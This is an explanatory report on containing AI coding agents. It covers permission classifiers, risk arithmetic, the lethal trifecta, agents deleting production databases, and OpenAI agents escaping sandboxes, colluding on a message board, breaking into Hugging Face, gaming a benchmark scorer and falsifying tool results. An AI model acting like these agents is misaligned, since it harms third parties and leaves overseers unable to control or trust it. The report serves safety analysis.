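What the user says in conversation also affects what the classifier blocks. If she writes "don't push", it blocks pushes until she lifts the restriction. To approve a blocked action, she has to name the specific risk. For example, permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch must name the branch. Restrictions like "don't push" can be lost when the harness condenses the conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

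When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, the action doesn't run.

Auto mode also ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because commands they cover would bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run one test command, still apply.

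When the classifier and the sandbox are both on, the agent lists the sites a command needs, and the classifier checks the list together with the command. If the classifier approves, those sites are opened for that command only, and the sandbox enforces the list while the command runs.

### How OpenAI and Cursor review actions

OpenAI's Auto-review checks only actions that already need approval, such as a command that has to leave the sandbox or an edit outside the project. A separate agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects. Low- and medium-risk actions can run if the policy allows them, high-risk actions need clear authorisation from the user, and critical-risk actions are refused. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

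OpenAI uses a separate reviewer whose only job is to decide whether the main agent's action should run. One reason, Trębacz and colleagues explain, is that an agent trained to complete tasks may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

In the snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer way forward after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, so three interruptions is consistent with OpenAI's estimate that Auto-review interrupts people roughly 200 times less often.

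OpenAI also used invented cases to test whether the reviewer would block dangerous actions. It refused 90.3% of cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The prompt-injection figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional actions the reviewer missed too minor to block.

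Anthropic commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs that included its own auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review. Three Claude models running in auto mode each faced 720 injection attempts, and none succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The attacks were designed for an older Claude model that was not in the comparison. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, and the test left out the protections in both companies' own browser tools, so the result doesn't establish which current product is safer.

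OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee. It does not review actions that stay inside the sandbox, and a deliberately deceptive model could make a harmful request look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, because a command to run a script reveals little about what the script does. This gives it information that Claude Code's classifier may lack, but also exposes it to text that an outsider could have written. Gomes and McPeak tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled actions from their company's sessions and on invented dangerous cases. They also ran cases repeatedly and tightened the reviewer's instructions where its verdict kept changing.

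In use, the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. These rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because each company sends a different selection of actions to its reviewer.

### Why users loosen the limits

An agent that waits for permission every few minutes can't finish a long task while its user is away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the tool's original defaults kept people from starting a large task and leaving it to run, and that some developers skipped the permission checks altogether.

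Sandboxes also stop some legitimate tools from working. On a Mac, common tools for managing code and cloud services may fail to make secure connections from inside Claude Code's sandbox, and some Git connections fail even when the site is permitted. If a tool needs only one more folder or site, the user can allow just that one. Other tools have to run outside the sandbox.

OpenAI saw similar reactions to its strict defaults. Some users switched to full access, and others wrote overly broad rules. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with "python", and one configuration always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox or approval prompts.

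Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. It also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

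Using bypass mode isn't always careless. Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine, and some of those sessions may have run in one. OpenAI likewise suggests turning off Codex's own sandbox when a container already provides the intended isolation, but warns that a malicious project could still send out anything inside that container, including the credentials Codex uses.

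Looser limits may increase output. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). But teams that adopt auto mode early may already rely more on agents, so the mode may not account for all of the difference.

OpenAI requires its own employees to use a sandbox and doesn't let them choose full access. The sandbox includes their usual development folders and allows access to expected sites. Unfamiliar sites need approval, and Auto-review handles approval requests. This gives employees fewer reasons to look for a way around the limits.

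Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, although its paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

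## How does the importance of the data within reach change the risk?

Two agents that make the same mistake equally often can pose very different risks. If one deletes a test database, someone spends a few minutes making another. If the other deletes the only record of a company's orders, the company may not survive. Risk analysts compare such cases by listing the harms that could happen over some period, multiplying the probability of each by the loss it would cause, and adding up the results:

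R = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Each p is the probability of one harm, and each L is the loss if that harm happens. A sandbox shrinks the agent's reach, which removes terms from the sum. A backup reduces the loss from a deletion but doesn't make the deletion less likely. A better-behaved model lowers the probabilities, including those of harms that nobody thought to list. Approval prompts and automated reviewers also lower probabilities by stopping some harmful actions before they run.

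More valuable data can also make a successful attack more likely, since attackers try harder to get it. In the Anthropic benchmark described earlier, attackers who kept trying succeeded far more often than those who tried once.

Few companies can put reliable numbers on these terms. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests a rougher test based on the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. OpenAI calls this the maximum completed effect. If a coding agent can propose a change but can't merge it, its maximum effect on the product is a bad proposal.

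### Secrecy, correctness and availability

US federal agencies rate potential losses on a scale that also works for AI agents. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates three kinds of loss. Confidentiality is lost when someone sees data they shouldn't, integrity when data is wrongly changed or destroyed, and availability when people can't use the data or system.

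Agencies rate each kind by the harm a breach could do to the organisation or individuals. A low rating means a limited effect, a moderate rating a serious one, and a high rating a severe or catastrophic one. The system's overall rating is the highest of the three. These ratings cover only the loss side of the formula, and NIST tells agencies to combine them with information about threats and vulnerabilities when they assess risk.

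An online shop might rate the things its coding agent can reach like this:

| Within the agent's reach | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The original customer database | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| A disposable copy of it | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A disposable database of invented customers | Low | Low | Low |
| A file with the password to the original | Moderate | Moderate | High |

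Only the invented data lowers all three ratings. Working on a copy protects the shop against deletion and bad edits, but a leak would do just as much harm because the copy contains the same names and addresses as the original.

The ratings leave out whether an action can be undone, which can matter as much as the value of the data. A shop that can restore a deleted database in ten minutes has a much smaller problem than one that can't restore it at all. Deletions are often easier to repair than incorrect changes, because people notice them quickly. If an agent changes a few thousand prices, the shop may replace its good backups with bad ones before anyone spots the error.

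Leaks are even harder to reverse, because outsiders can't be made to forget what they have read. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out limits what the agent can send that way, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them through another permitted channel.

The risk also depends on whether the data gives access to other systems. A small password file may have no value of its own, but it should be rated at least as important as the most important system it unlocks. Pirch and colleagues point out that general-purpose assistants need their users' keys and account credentials to work at all, and that people already trust them with tasks as sensitive as stock trades.

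### A worked example with two databases

Suppose the shop runs two agents that each complete 10,000 tasks a year. Each agent wrongly deletes the database it is working on in an average of one task out of 10,000, so the shop should expect about one deletion a year from each.

The first agent works on a disposable copy, which costs $50 of staff time to replace. The second has write access to the original, and losing it would cost $200,000 in missed orders and repairs. The table shows the expected loss from deletions for each agent, and how that loss changes when the shop alters one thing at a time. All the figures are invented.

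| Set-up | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Disposable copy | 1 × $50 | $50 |
| Original | 1 × $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Original, with a model that errs a tenth as often | 0.1 × $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Original, with a backup that cuts the loss to $10,000 | 1 × $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Original, with both | 0.1 × $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Disposable copy, plus a password to the original | 0.99 × $50 + 0.01 × $200,000 | about $2,050 |

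If the shop changed only the model, the new model would have to make this mistake 4,000 times less often for the second agent to be as safe as the first.

In the last row, someone has left the password to the original database in a settings file next to the copy. In one mistake out of a hundred, the first agent finds the password and deletes the original instead. The agent makes mistakes no more often than before, but the expected loss is about 41 times higher, and almost all of it comes from a database the agent was never supposed to touch. If the password also opens the backups, they may not help.

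The comparison changes again if each agent also has a 1% chance per year of leaking the customer list, at a cost of $1 million. That adds $10,000 to both expected losses. The total for the agent working on the copy without the password rises to $10,050, nearly all of it from leaks. Filling the copy with invented customers would reduce that loss, since keeping the password out of reach doesn't protect the customer list.

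Expected loss is an average, and the loss in any one year can be very different. With these figures, the second agent would delete nothing in about 37% of years, so one year without a deletion is weak evidence that it is safe. A single loss of $200,000 also adds the same amount to the average as 4,000 losses of $50, though only the first could bankrupt a small shop.

### The lethal trifecta

Some combinations of access are much more dangerous than their parts. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of the following:

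- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

According to Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", untrusted content lets an attacker give the agent instructions, private data gives the attacker something to steal, and an outgoing channel carries that data to the attacker. If the agent lacks any one of these, this kind of theft fails. Removing one therefore takes a whole term out of the formula's sum, whereas a filter that catches most attacks only lowers that term's probability.

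Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this weakness, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. They can't do that for users who connect tools from several companies, because each tool may be harmless on its own. A single tool can also supply the whole combination. One connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, could read public posts from strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

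He distrusts products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks, and writes that in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". An attacker can easily try again, so the attempts that get through matter more than the average detection rate.

Models may have improved since June 2025, when Willison wrote that attackers could "easily" trick an agent with all three features. In the more recent Trajectory Labs evaluation, attacks on Anthropic's newest models almost never succeeded, but a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks as they went. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most defences had reported attack success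 rates near zero. A group of 500 human attackers defeated all 12.

That study is from October 2025, so it doesn't cover the newest models, but it suggests that anyone protecting valuable data should plan for an attacker who adapts. A one-in-a-thousand chance of loss per attempt is easy to accept for a throwaway project but may be too high for a hospital's records. Willison was still applying the trifecta to new products in 2026.

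The other main objection is that the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no way to send data out can still follow a stranger's instruction to delete it. Willison acknowledged this gap and welcomed a rule from Meta that addresses it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the trifecta to cover damage as well as theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

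- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" covers actions such as editing a record, deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant that an attacker could hijack through a spam message. Its developers could let it read only mail from trusted senders, keep it away from the real inbox, or have a person check each message before it goes out. Each option blocks the attack at a different point and has a different drawback for the user. An agent's permissions may also change partway through a session. For example, it might search the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

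Willison later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as "safe", even though such an agent could do harm without seeing any private data. One of the rule's creators replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without that access can only change things of little importance, such as files in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply is reasonable, but it means the rule works only if developers correctly judge which systems matter, and they can easily get this wrong when a forgotten password connects a test system to a real one.

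mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) raises a different question, which is whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. It matters for agents that save notes between sessions. An agent could read hostile text in a session where it has no sensitive access, save the text to its memory, and act on it in a later session where it does. Each session would follow the rule on its own. OpenAI lists this kind of lasting influence among the failures that companies should test for, and recommends isolating and reviewing anything an agent remembers.

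The rule is also hard to apply to everyday coding. An agent that fixes a bug in a private project may read documentation written by strangers, see confidential code and install packages over the network, which gives it all three properties. Meta falls back on supervision in such cases, but the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. Meta accepts that a user may confirm a warning blindly and that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents working in the background. It is looking into using other agents as supervisors.

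Neither rule protects against an agent's own mistakes, and Meta acknowledges this about its Rule of Two. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can access and change some production systems. It satisfies the rule as long as it reads only trusted material, but it could still delete a production database without any attacker involved.

### When agents deleted production data

Coding agents have deleted important data several times. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a browser-based software development company, wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to AI Eng Simplified (2026). The user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on code and actions, but this was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the database. Lemkin wrote at the time that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but that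 it worked when he tried it.

The best-documented case happened on 26 February 2026 to DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems. Terraform keeps a list of everything it manages, called a state file. Claude had advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he put them in one set-up to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

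Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file, which lists the infrastructure Terraform manages, was still on the old one. Without that record, Terraform began building duplicates of what already existed. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over the old Terraform folder, and the agent unpacked it and replaced the new state file with the old one. The agent then ran a Terraform command to remove everything listed in the state file, which now included the real course platform. The command deleted the network, the servers, the automatic backups and the database, which held two and a half years of student work.

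The database was lost because of the shared set-up, the old state file and an agent with permission to delete everything on it. Fortune (2026) blamed a small set-up mistake on the new laptop, which had created the duplicates. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

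A similar accident hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026. The AI Incident Database records that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. The agent found an access token on the user's computer for Railway, the company that hosted the database, and used it to delete the storage volume holding the production data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. A single request could wipe the live data and the backups stored with it, without confirmation.

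Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, largely agrees about the causes. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but this one covered the customer's whole account, and the steps for creating a token hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but requests sent directly by programs took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests. It keeps disaster backups at another site and recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April.

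Lost data can't always be fully recovered. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), published on 30 July 2026, Antipov (2026) describes a developer whose agent, running Claude Opus 5, mistook production for a test environment. Only part of the data could be restored from backups. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), published the same day, mentions an agent that responded to a warning about a database's structure by dropping 87 tables. This may be the same incident. Madden, who works for the database tool maker Prisma, argues that such disasters are failures of the tools more than of the agents. Prisma has a commercial interest in that view, though the PocketOS case partly supports it.

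| Case | What the agent could reach | What it deleted | What came back |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database, despite a declared freeze | Records on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | The database, through a rollback |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The whole production set-up and its backups | The course platform and 2.5 years of student work | The database, after about 24 hours |
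| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for the customer's whole hosting account | The production database and the backups stored with it | All the data, within three days |
| Claude Opus 5 case, July 2026 | A production database, with unrestricted permissions | The database | Part of the data |

In the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the customer's ordinary backups disappeared along with the data, and each company recovered from a copy the agent couldn't reach. A backup lowers the loss only if the mistake that destroys the original can't also destroy the backup. Afterwards Grigorev set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, added protection against deletion and began testing daily that a backup could be restored. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous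 command.

The PocketOS case closely resembles the last row of the worked example. The agent was working in staging, where a mistake should have done little harm, but it could reach a token that gave access to production. A credential proxy would have hidden the token, but the agent might still have used the token's account-wide access through the proxy. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion.

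One mistake can also lead to others. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent may make a wrong decision and then make things worse by taking further actions based on it. At DataTalks.Club, the deletion was part of an attempt to clean up an earlier error. The probability that an agent with wide access causes a large loss therefore depends on both how often it makes small mistakes and what it does after them.

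There are many more reports, though the evidence for some is thin. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished television season from a production server. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes the alleged deletion of a developer's files. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells data security products, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. We can't estimate the probability of such damage from this count without also knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

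### Do agents take more care with important data?

The worked example assumed that an agent makes the same mistake equally often on a copy of the data and on the original. A careful employee would probably slow down before deleting something that can't be replaced. If agents do the same, access to production is less risky than the example suggests.

Abdelwahab doubts that agents are reliably more careful with production data. He argues that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things, while an agent often fails to distinguish them or misidentifies which one it is working on. An agent can be cautious only about data it recognises as important. In the July 2026 case, the agent took its environment to be a test environment, so a tendency to be more careful with production data might not have helped.

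Claude showed some caution at DataTalks.Club when it advised Grigorev to keep the two sites separate. But accidents are a poor way to study caution, because cases where an agent stops to check before deleting a database usually go unreported. The cases also differ in their models, tools, tasks and permissions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the data's value.

An experiment could test whether an agent is more careful when the data matters more. Researchers would give one model the same task many times, with the same tools and permissions, and change only whether the database was a spare copy or the sole original, or whether a deletion could be undone. They would then compare how often the agent deleted the database and how often it stopped to ask. A company without such results for its own agent should assume that the agent will be as careless with the original as with a copy.

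## Where have containment boundaries failed, and can a better sandbox be enough?

An agent's actions can reach real systems even when its sandbox works as designed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That count mixes containment failures with other misbehaviour and, like Cyera's, gives no failure rate. Companies and researchers have disclosed five kinds of containment failure.

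### Five ways a boundary can fail

Most sandboxes leave a network connection open for downloads. Containment fails when the agent can use that connection for more than its designers intended, or when the software guarding it has a flaw. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes a related gap in which an agent's permissions specified which booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

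Sandboxes that are isolated from each other may still share a service, such as a store of software packages. If agents can write to the service and read from it, they can exchange messages through it, much as Lampson's confined program could leak data through storage that an outsider later reads. A flaw in the service also affects every sandbox that uses it.

Another weak point is the kernel that a container shares with its host. Virtual machines don't share the host's kernel, but *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

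Containment sometimes fails without anything breaking, because someone has put the boundary in the wrong place. Anthropic and Google ran security tests in an outside company's environment that turned out to have direct internet access. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) comments that this isn't technically a defeat of a sandbox, but is in a way worse.

The last kind of failure happens outside the sandbox, when a trusted program on the host acts on a file that the agent was allowed to write, such as the altered Git hook described earlier. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, stresses that the agent never has to leave the sandbox. In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven working escapes from widely used coding agents. Karliner (2026), in *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples*, concludes that sandboxing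 an agent is not the same as containing it.

Stronger isolation between the agent and the host's kernel helps with only one of these five. The others depend on what people connect to the sandbox, how they set it up and what they do with its output.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The largest known containment failure began inside OpenAI and ended in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It combined a permitted route out of the sandbox, a shared service and a shared kernel.

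OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability before release to decide which safeguards they need. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work so it could measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart. They could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted and all the sandboxes shared. This service could reach the internet to fetch packages.

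According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble started during training, before the tests. On 8 May 2026, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package service but failed. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the service asking for someone to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to reply, using the service as a message board. They didn't have to break into anything to use it, because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

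By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the package service to reach the open internet. In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had found another way online and set up a new board.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed online, and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used credentials like these, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to enter its production infrastructure. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to groups of servers. They went from one worker to that level of access in less than 13 hours.

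Agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 19 July, some of them used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of its host machine, and agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports that the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

### Missed warnings

*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists three occasions when OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they entered Hugging Face.

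| Warning | Time before the intrusion on 11 July | Response |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Late May: an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | About six weeks | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June: a security alert led responders to ExploitGym and the message board | 14 days | The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop |
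| 5 July: responders found that someone had taken over the package service | 6 days | OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests |

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the intrusion. OpenAI announced its involvement a day later.

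OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had improved the monitor with the incident in mind, so this is a favourable test. An earlier alert might not have changed much, because people had already seen the activity six weeks before and had no rule requiring them to stop the run.

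### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company and published their findings on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

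Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board, but of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% took part, some only briefly. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its security filters turned off.

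Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. But they had read the benchmark's published description and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. Most of their joint work went into learning about this check or finding a way to fool it, rather than getting the answers, and that work led them to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the information they were looking for there couldn't have raised their scores.

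Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. One paused to consider whether it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical."

Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained at least one tool call with a falsified result. The investigators found only small, obvious attempts, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

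The three researchers' figures for the scale of the activity are fairly solid. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their data covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain. They couldn't read some 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

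OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates and could remove non-public information, and the investigators could not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. Jackson and Ford object that a company with so much at stake decided who investigated and what they saw. The investigators say that OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more data, and that they noted any important removals in the report.

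### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there.

Many of these tasks are probably impossible, though some may just be hard. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents on such tasks had no legitimate way to succeed, but they rarely gave up. The longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the board.

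Training had probably made this worse. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for getting around a broken or missing tool, and that such probing became more common as training went on. The model was also trained during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. A leaky sandbox can therefore do lasting harm, because a model that is rewarded for using a leak during training may learn to look for others.

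### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, cut its research sandboxes off from outside networks and began requiring a microVM for each one. It later removed the package service from that environment altogether and shut down the research model. Its longer-term plan, which was still partly under way when it reported in August, covers three areas of containment:

- Workload isolation: high-risk or untrusted code has to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that such sandboxes can still reach.
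- Network isolation: high-risk work gets no direct or indirect internet access, though some of it can use a controlled store of saved web content. One set of network limits applies at the sandbox and a separate set at the surrounding cluster, so that a single break shouldn't open a route out.
- Testing: OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly, because a boundary that was sound last month may not survive this month's changes.

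OpenAI also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the June mistake more directly than any change to the sandbox.

The work delayed other research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. In late September, according to Green, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent got out again and contacted a chatbot on the internet. This escape shows that the August changes hadn't blocked every way out, but it doesn't show that the new design is unsound, since OpenAI was still introducing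 it.

### An engineering failure or a problem with the model?

Many security specialists attribute the incident to poor containment. *Agent Sandboxing*, by the coding-agent company OpenHands, blames the proxy rather than the model. It argues that the safest design gives an agent no outbound network path and supplies packages from a private copy containing only what the task needs. Paganini (2026), in *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests*, likewise blames excessive access and weakly isolated test infrastructure, and dismisses talk of an AI takeover. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is the lack of any way to tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

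Plenty of evidence supports this side. The agents shared one login to a service they could all write to, responders saw the message board and let the test continue, and the kernel flaw used on 19 July was already public. OpenAI also put its effort in the wrong place. The Stack, a technology news site, describes a talk in which one of the company's engineers argued for microVMs over containers and gVisor, although the weak point at the time was a service the sandboxes were allowed to use.

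Others think better engineering will only help temporarily. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she argues that a company can harden its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable in six months and will search for holes if they have the same motivations. On this view, developers have to train models that don't try to escape, so that a hole in the sandbox does less harm.

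Some evidence supports this view too. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got through it by combining flaws that nobody knew about. That fits Saltzer and Schroeder's warning that failing to find a way out proves little. The early July repairs also lasted only a few days.

Anthropic works to reduce both the likelihood of agent failures and the damage they could do. It finds that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while agents' wider access has increased the damage a failure could do.

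### Green's argument

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, tried to referee this dispute in his essay of 30 September 2026. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies haven't contained their agents properly, so the escapes don't yet show whether the models or the infrastructure are at fault.
2. Better walls won't be enough, because useful agents need information, and information has to come in from somewhere. A prison with perfect walls still has a gate through which visitors and packages pass all day.
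3. Someone therefore has to watch the gate. Agents produce too much data for people to read, and people might not recognise disguised malicious data if they saw it. The guard will have to be another model, which Green calls a warden.
4. The company must be able to trust the warden, which also has to be reasonably intelligent compared with the agent it guards. A company that can't build models it trusts therefore gains little from a guarded sandbox.
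5. Even a well-meaning agent may obey the wrong person. Many such agents, each inside a working sandbox, could pass a malicious instruction from one to the next by email or in shared documents.

Green agrees with the security specialists on the first point and is closer to the other camp on the next three. His last point is a separate worry that he thinks neither camp has addressed.

### Do the premises hold?

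His first premise is well supported for OpenAI. Green goes further and infers that the company had effectively no security team with clear authority over training and testing. He can't see this from outside, but OpenAI's admission that it needed clearer rules on who can stop a run gives his inference some support. If nobody has tried serious containment, the incident can't show whether it would have worked, so neither camp can use the incident as evidence.

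Some agents need much less access to information than others, and these sometimes include the agents with the most dangerous skills. A personal assistant is useless without access to its owner's email, but an agent taking ExploitGym wasn't supposed to need the internet at all. OpenAI now keeps its high-risk work off the internet.

But isolation can also prompt agents to look for a way out. The agent with the spreadsheet task on 8 May started probing because OpenAI had cut it off from documents the task required. If a company closes an exit without checking which tasks depend on it, it creates more impossible tasks like this one. Green quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team who says such checks are hard because thousands of researchers keep changing thousands of training environments, and any change can undermine the assumptions behind that environment's security.

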